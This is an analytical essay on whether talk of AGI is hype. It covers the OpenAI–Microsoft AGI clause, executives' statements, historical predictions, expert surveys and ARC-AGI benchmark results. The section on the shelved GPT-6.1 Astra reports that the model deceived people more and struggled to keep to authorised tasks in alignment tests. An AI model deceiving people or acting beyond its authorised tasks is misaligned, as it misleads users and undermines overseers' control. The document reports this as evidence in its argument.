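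The charge of hype is weaker against claims about what the models can do. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, but that proficiency turned out to bring many other abilities with it. The AI Now Institute endorses the view that AI can't create and can only reflect or remix what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026. The evidence is better for the charge that companies are overconfident. In a 2025 survey, 76% of nearly 500 researchers doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, while company leaders were talking as if the route were clear.

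The AI Now Institute also argues that AGI has a "market-preserving function", because if AGI always seems about to arrive, investors keep paying for chips and data centres, which favours the few companies that already have them. It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on AI, partly from fear of Japan, and got little of what it had been promised. The comparison is a fair warning about promises that rest on more computing power. However, large-scale computing has since produced LLMs, so the earlier failure is weak evidence about whether the next increase will deliver what is promised.

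### Promises that nobody can check yet

Most hype ends when a product disappoints people. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why talk of AGI has survived many disappointments. Ordinary hype concerns something people will soon be able to try. What he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, which makes the promise nearly impossible to verify now. Promoters of a narrow technology such as insulin find it hard to recover from failure because it has to do a particular job, whereas promoters of a vaguer technology can change what they are promising.

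Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, including what it is, when it will come, how it will make money and whether it will kill us. He argues that each one gives promoters leeway, so they can present AGI as close enough to justify investment today but too distant for anyone to hold them to account.

The description "deep hype" fits some statements about AGI very well, but every project that takes decades involves promises that nobody can check at the start. Belsunces Gonçalves puts nuclear fusion in the same category, yet fusion researchers can still publish how much energy each experiment produced. Honest long-term research differs from deep hype in that its supporters say which results along the way would count against them. Some AGI advocates do give dates. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date that will soon pass.

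He also writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles. That would be strong evidence for the charge of profiting from belief, but he doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds. He traces AGI's politics partly to Goertzel, a critic of centralised government, whom he wrongly credits with coining the term.

### Whether warnings of doom are advertisements

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. OpenAI wrote in its 2015 founding announcement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do. Hanna and Bender think that optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and pessimists such as Yudkowsky both believe in a coming robot god. The AI Now Institute argues that the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful,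 encourage an arms race with China and draw more people to AI. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such warnings "wishful worries", meaning imagined threats that crowd out real problems.

The argument that warnings of catastrophe are a way to promote AI is plausible for investors. If a swarm of agents could take over the internet, it could presumably also do a lot of office work. The argument is less plausible for customers and governments. Airlines don't sell tickets by talking about crashes, because that would scare customers away, and warnings of catastrophe also invite laws that restrict the product.

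The AI Now Institute's claim is mostly about effects, and it can be true even if everyone is sincere. Yudkowsky wants people to stop building these systems, so if his warnings have helped the industry, they have backfired. A warning can be correct even if it speeds up the thing it warns of. Szilard helped write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter encouraged the United States to start work on such a bomb.

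### What the AGI clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft attached financial consequences to reaching AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in exchange for exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence that covered only pre-AGI technology. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that system would then fall outside Microsoft's licence.

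The clause let OpenAI take an investor's money and still keep AGI for its stated mission, while Microsoft got everything short of AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, The Information reports, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. In emails from early 2018 that GeekWire found among the court documents, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Microsoft also invested because its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected most of the money to come from selling cloud computing.

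Once OpenAI's models became valuable, the AGI clause became a threat to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI had capped investors' returns in 2019, so this condition kept it from using AGI to cut them off before its technology could pay them in full.

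Hanna and Bender and the AI Now Institute present the $100 billion profit threshold as the companies' definition of AGI. The Decoder describes it as an addition to the older test, so a system still had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Hanna and Bender are right that a financial arrangement shaped the definition, though the companies didn't necessarily believe that intelligence consists of profit. The definition is also less precise than it looks, because judging whether a system has the *ability* to generate $100 billion requires a forecast. OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029.

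Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed laboratories' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10%. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* uses Nadella's phrase to sum up Microsoft's doubts about OpenAI.

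In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, but verified AGI would end its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue (Microsoft, 2025). *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from April 2026, puts that share at 20%.

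OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to declare AGI and get the panel to agree, but it didn't do so. On February 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed. This counts against the simplest version of the hype claim, that a company announces AGI whenever doing so would make money. But a claim that experts will check against a written definition is much riskier than a claim at a press briefing.

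Two months later the companies dropped the test. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft's licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this wording to mean the AGI clause is no longer in force.

We can't tell how likely OpenAI thought AGI was from its willingness to give up the clause. The newsletter writer Alex Heath thinks the right to sell its products through other cloud providers, and so get more computing power, was clearly worth more to OpenAI than whatever AGI meant (Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*). But the clause's value was the chance of verified AGI before 2030 multiplied by what OpenAI would gain from it, and that gain was smaller because Microsoft had already secured the models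 that came after AGI.

### How OpenAI's leaders have used the word

In January 2025 Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). He gave no date for building it, so no later event could prove him wrong. In an interview published the same week, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress because they were more specific. The article about that interview was nevertheless headlined *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (PYMNTS), so some of the hype evidently comes from journalists.

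Later that month, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, but Altman denied them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). In August, when CNBC asked whether the new GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, he answered, "I think it's not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). He has also suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*).

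The term "AGI" returned to OpenAI's publicity in September 2026. The company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the smartest and best aligned in the world. Brockman mentioned the "AGI era" at the press briefing rather than on the page, and said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Siegler concludes that OpenAI now treats AGI as a marketing term and has nothing to lose by using it, though he thinks such announcements will feed the public backlash against AI.

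The record supports a charge of vagueness against OpenAI's leaders better than one of constant exaggeration, since Altman talked AGI down about as often as he talked it up. They used the term to express ambition but called it unhelpful when asked whether a particular product qualified. The company never declared that it had achieved AGI while doing so would have had legal consequences. A little over four months after those consequences ended, its president welcomed the public to the AGI era.

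There is an innocent explanation. Astra was a much better model than its predecessors, and the term "AGI", which seemed clear in 2018, may have become less useful as machines became very good at some tasks and stayed poor at others. OpenAI could make that explanation more convincing by publishing a list of results that would show a model is not AGI.

### What a motive can and cannot show

The most common reply is that having a motive to make a claim doesn't make it false. Drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, and many of their drugs do work. The reply is correct, but a motive does make someone's word weaker evidence.

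If you think there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, a company's announcement that it is near should barely change your mind. A company that gains from optimism might say so 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, which should raise your estimate only to about 22%. An observer with nothing to gain might say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, which should raise it to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why critics can ignore most announcements without calling anyone a liar. They can't ignore a computer-checked proof for the same reason, because its validity doesn't depend on who paid for it.

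Critics also have motives. *The Myth of AGI* recommends Hanna and Bender's own book, *The AI Con*, and a sceptic with a large audience has an incentive to stay sceptical. Their arguments need the same scrutiny as their opponents' arguments.

Advocates can also point out that belief in AGI predates heavy investment in it. The researchers who met in 2006 had little funding, yet some of them already thought AGI was close. This is good evidence that people can hold the belief without a financial motive, though it also shows that such people can be badly overconfident. The AI Now Institute answers that companies revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. That answer is reasonable because the charge of hype concerns why a claim keeps circulating, and a few dozen enthusiasts could not have put AGI on governments' agendas.

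Scientists with no company to promote make similar claims. Chen and his colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that today's models are AGI, are academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Critics reply that this independence is often incomplete. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, received generous funding from Musk, who has an AI company. A better reply is that independent scientists disagree with each other, as the 2025 survey shows. The support of some of them makes it hard to dismiss AGI as a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

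### The model that OpenAI shelved

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than what its executives say. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September it shelved the release, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

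If OpenAI talked about dangerous AI only to impress investors, it would have had little reason to hold back a finished product while rivals were releasing theirs. A critic can answer that any company would withhold a product that deceives its customers, since selling it could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and even an insincere company might accept a delay of a month or so to appear cautious.

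The decision is still reasonable evidence that OpenAI takes some safety problems seriously, but not that AGI is near. A model can exceed its instructions because it is very capable or because it is unreliable, and customers would have reason to complain either way.

### Why revenue and investment are weak evidence

Advocates sometimes answer the charge of hype by arguing that customers and investors would not pay so much for nothing. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). This is good evidence that the products are useful. But people pay for what a model can do now, and a product can make a lot of money without general intelligence, as the iPhone does by bringing Apple about $200 billion a year.

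The figures also depend on accounting. Companies often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In September, OpenAI's annualised revenue was widely reported as $70 billion. Axios explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this number had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full. Without the adjustment it was $50 billion, which is still a great deal of money, but the $20 billion difference was unrelated to what any model could do.

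Critics can misuse the accounts too. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. That may be a reason not to buy its shares, but it doesn't show that AGI is hype, because a company could go bankrupt while building AGI. Nor would steady profits show that AGI is coming, since they could come from chatbots that never become AGI.

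Investment is better evidence of what people expect, but it doesn't show how likely they think AGI is. An investor who sees a 5% chance that a company will one day be worth $2 trillion can reasonably value that chance at $100 billion, before discounting for the wait. Investors may also expect to profit from ordinary products, or fear being left behind by a rival. Microsoft had both reasons to invest in OpenAI in 2019, when its executives thought AGI was a fantasy. By October 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion and held a stake worth about $135 billion, although no one had declared AGI.

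A company's revenue can also stall while its models keep improving. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, during those two months.

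## What past predictions and expert surveys show

The charge of hype depends partly on past predictions, because if people who predict a date for AGI are nearly always too early, we have a reason to discount the next date. The best-known predictions failed, but forecasters have also expected particular abilities to arrive much later than they did.

### The famous early predictions

Herbert Simon, co-author of the General Problem Solver, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite his 1965 book for this, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some kinds of manual work, problem-solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level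 AI. But Simon thought machines would be technically able to do those jobs too, and in 1980 they couldn't do most of them. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

The prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, is much less reliable. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser also distrusts the article because Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot roaming the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Critics can instead cite what Minsky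 did write in 1967, that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Some forecasters pushed their dates back as time passed. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first guess.

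Most computer scientists were more cautious than these men. In a 1972 survey, researchers working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that 17 chose twenty years or less, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty. Bold predictions are easier to remember, so the famous ones make the whole field look more confident than it was.

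Company leaders have made similar mistakes since. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000...*, offered to bet against him. By April 2024 he had moved his date forward, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (quoted in Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*). When 2025 ended, the leading models still couldn't store new long-term memories, so he was wrong on most readings of "smarter". In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but it had not for programmers in general.

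A failed prediction counts mainly against the reasoning behind it. Some early researchers believed that the abilities that make a great chess player also underlie the rest of human thought, so they mistook progress in chess for progress toward general intelligence. Anyone who now infers AGI from a few exam results may be making the same mistake. Extrapolating a measured trend across many kinds of work is a different method, and the early failures are weak evidence about whether its predictions will be more accurate.

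### Abilities that came sooner than expected

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reviews predictions made in 2022 by 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who have proven records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how well models would score on three well-known benchmarks. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that the institute could settle by mid-2025, many of which were not about AI.

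One surprising medal could be luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. If one of the five had been harder too, the models might have missed gold and the 2.3% forecast might have seemed reasonable. But this also means that models had reached this level before the olympiad, and luck doesn't explain why the forecasts for the other benchmarks were also too low.

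Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu doubted that AGI would come soon, and in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* they offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by the end of 2025. The milestones included olympiad gold, high scores on competition mathematics and programming, a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. AI succeeded at the mathematics but not the dishwashing, and traders in Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* came to put the pair's chance of winning at 8%.

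AI's progress in mathematics surprised a later panel too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Researchers used AI to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That is consistent with the forecast, but if we spread the 60% evenly over fifteen years, the panel gave the first year only about a 4% chance.

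Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that nobody can predict when we will solve. They distinguish "grind", which takes only enough work and money, from insight, which may come at any time. People predict grind fairly well. If AGI still needs an insight, we should put less trust in precise dates for its arrival, whether early or late.

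### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions have held up pretty well but that he was a little too optimistic overall.

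Brooks was too optimistic mainly about machines in the physical world. He had thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025 and one that gets around an ordinary cluttered home as early as 2026. By January he had seen neither. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), written mid-year, he settled seven more predictions before their dates. One was that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028.

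Brooks's record on language is mixed. He predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. ChatGPT fits this prediction, though Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be a language model. He also expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025. He judges that prediction too optimistic, because LLMs need another mechanism for lasting memory.

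The scoring favours him in two ways. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something comes early, so a person who expects little of every technology will score well in most years. Brooks is also his own judge. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but he says they don't deliver what companies promised, because remote workers can tell a car what to do. He labels such cases "hemming and hawing". That is a fair description of Waymo's technology, but a passenger might reasonably say that the service has arrived. (He is more generous about his prediction for fifty cities, where he lets Waymo's kind of service count.)

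The scorecard is good evidence that robots have developed more slowly than their makers promised. It is weaker evidence about AGI defined by cognitive work, because few of his predictions concern tasks that can be done entirely on a computer.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage (December 30, 2024), sets out a bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Judges acceptable to both will score the bet. To break even, Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage...*, 54 people collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

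The bet leaves out physical tasks, so slow progress in robotics can't decide it. Judges may count a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks, which include following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game. Two require an expert's skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

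Even if AI does all six easier tasks, Brundage needs it to do two of the hardest four. Translating proofs looks the most likely, since GPT-6 Astra has already formalised a long one. The bet may then depend on whether AI can write a great book or screenplay, or make a great discovery, with little or no human help, and Marcus wins if it fails at all three.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

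Critics often joke that human-level AI has been twenty years away for as long as anyone has worked on it. Armstrong and Sotala tested this using 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group.

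Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 other predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions. They also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for the idea. Only 22% of the dates they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

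Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison between experts and others rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used did not record who was an expert. It recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

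| Forecasters | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The clustering remains, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or to write about the future. The collection also leaves out most people who had no striking date to announce. MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) acknowledges that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions. AI Impacts (2015) compared public statements with surveys and very roughly estimated that the statements' dates were less than a decade earlier. That bias is too small to explain a forecast that is wrong by half a century.

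The joke wouldn't show that AGI is far away even if it were exactly true. If people say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, their forecasts carry no information, so neither critics arguing for a later date nor advocates arguing for an earlier one can use them as evidence.

### How much the wording of a survey matters

Surveys avoid some of this bias because researchers answer whether or not they have a bold opinion. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Grace's team asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The team asked the rest the same question about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116.

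An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Each person answered only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. People who got the occupation question also had to think about particular jobs first, which may have made automation seem harder. The gap is much bigger than most disagreements between advocates and sceptics, so it is misleading to quote 2047 as "the date experts expect".

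The trend may be more informative than the dates, since the same wording should bias the answers in much the same way each time. In the previous year's survey, the two dates were 2060 and 2164. They had moved 13 and 48 years earlier by the next survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years, although it considers none of the forecasts especially reliable. The groups read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent groups would be.

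Critics more often cite a survey published in March 2025 by an AAAI panel on the future of AI research, in which 76% of researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. But the question didn't cover when AGI would come, or whether scaling together with new ideas would produce it. A researcher who expected one more breakthrough in 2027 and AGI in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI impossible. Most respondents also opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems.

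### Forecasts made in 2026

The panel that Murphy and colleagues reported on answered new questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

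The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. The equivalent date for superforecasters was 2047. Headlines tend to omit the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, which makes about 20% overall.

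The institute published no earlier forecast from the panel of when AGI will arrive for comparison, but it repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040. On a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. The experts' median guess was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The record was then 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This again shows that experts can underestimate how fast AI improves at computer work, though it doesn't show how wrong they are about office jobs in general.

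Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, expect much faster progress. Two of them helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. They estimate that real progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and they have moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They focus on an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

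Their simplest model starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers, and assumes that the gain (this number minus one) doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, with a target of 20. To reach that target, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4, which would shorten the time to 13 months. A speed-up of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as about the lowest plausible figure, would lengthen it to 44 months.

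These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Brendan Halstead's version of the fuller model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowers it to 60% because the model may have left something out. The gap between his forecast and the panel's date of 2050 is smaller than it looks, because an AI could replace programmers years before it outperforms top professionals in every other desk job.

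## What test results show about generality

Whether an AI that can replace programmers will soon replace lawyers and accountants depends on how far its abilities carry over to other work. Test scores can help show this, but a high score isn't always evidence of general ability. The model may have seen the questions in training, it may have passed only on the best of several attempts, or an engineer may have written software to guide it through that particular test. The strongest evidence is a model succeeding nearly every time, without tailored help, on kinds of task its developers did not prepare for. Few benchmarks meet all these conditions, and one that does can stop meeting them within months, because developers start preparing for any test that becomes famous.

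### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is that every area enclosed by a green line turns yellow. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

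ARC Prize announced a second version of its test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, with the same format but more demanding rules. In one puzzle, a key at the top of the grid matches each colour to a number of holes, and the solver has to recolour the shapes below according to how many holes they have. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the organisers kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. So people can collectively solve all of ARC-AGI-2, but a typical person can't necessarily do so alone.

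The third version, from March 2026, consists of games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but it has no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to learn this by pressing the controls and watching what happens. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the standard is a little higher than an average person's performance.

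| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (standard harness), 99.9% (adapted) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard harness), 100% (adapted) |

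*ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), reports the o3 score, and the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the figure for March 2026. Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Critics can point out that scores fell each time the test changed. The same o3 that solved about half of the first version's puzzles scored 3% on the second version's, which look almost identical on the page. What it had learned about grid puzzles did not carry over to harder rules. Models then improved on the second version but started near zero on the third. Critics can argue that a truly general system should not have to start again for each new kind of puzzle.

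Advocates can reply that models are catching up faster each time. Models took about five years to come close to human scores on the first version, about twenty months on the second, and about six months on the third if we accept the adapted harness. If this continues, the period in which people can do a new kind of puzzle and models can't may become too short to matter much.

The reason the scores rose is less clear. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles hidden, so a model can't have just memorised the answers, but developers can train on the public puzzles and on thousands of imitations. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual number codes for colours without having been told them, which suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training. The third version also has public games to practise on. A high score on the hidden games therefore shows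 that a model can learn a new game, but perhaps only one similar to games it has seen before.

Some of Astra's behaviour looks like more than the result of practice. In a separate test that let the model run its own code, it wrote software for each game. For the maze, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one to fight the guards, then one to predict where the patrols would go, and it checked those predictions against what it saw. Nobody had supplied these tools, and the model chose what to build based on what it had found out so far.

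### Why one model has two scores

The harness is the software around a model during a test. With ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, a model loses its earlier reasoning between requests and keeps only any notes it wrote. ARC Prize also reports results from a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features the model's developer offers its customers. These features keep the earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

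Astra's results suggest that memory matters more here than long reasoning. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum, and 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning set to "none". In the games it solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things again.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its headline. The adapter contains no information about the games and works the same way for any long job. The people who set the human standard could remember their previous moves, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the standard harness. It thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and it needs one set of conditions to compare rival companies. The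 choice of harness can also change which model leads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Other kinds of help do undermine a score. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. A weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96% by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A player with a manual doesn't have to discover the rules, so the second score reflects reading and following instructions rather than exploring the unknown. The result is still useful because it shows that one model can teach another.

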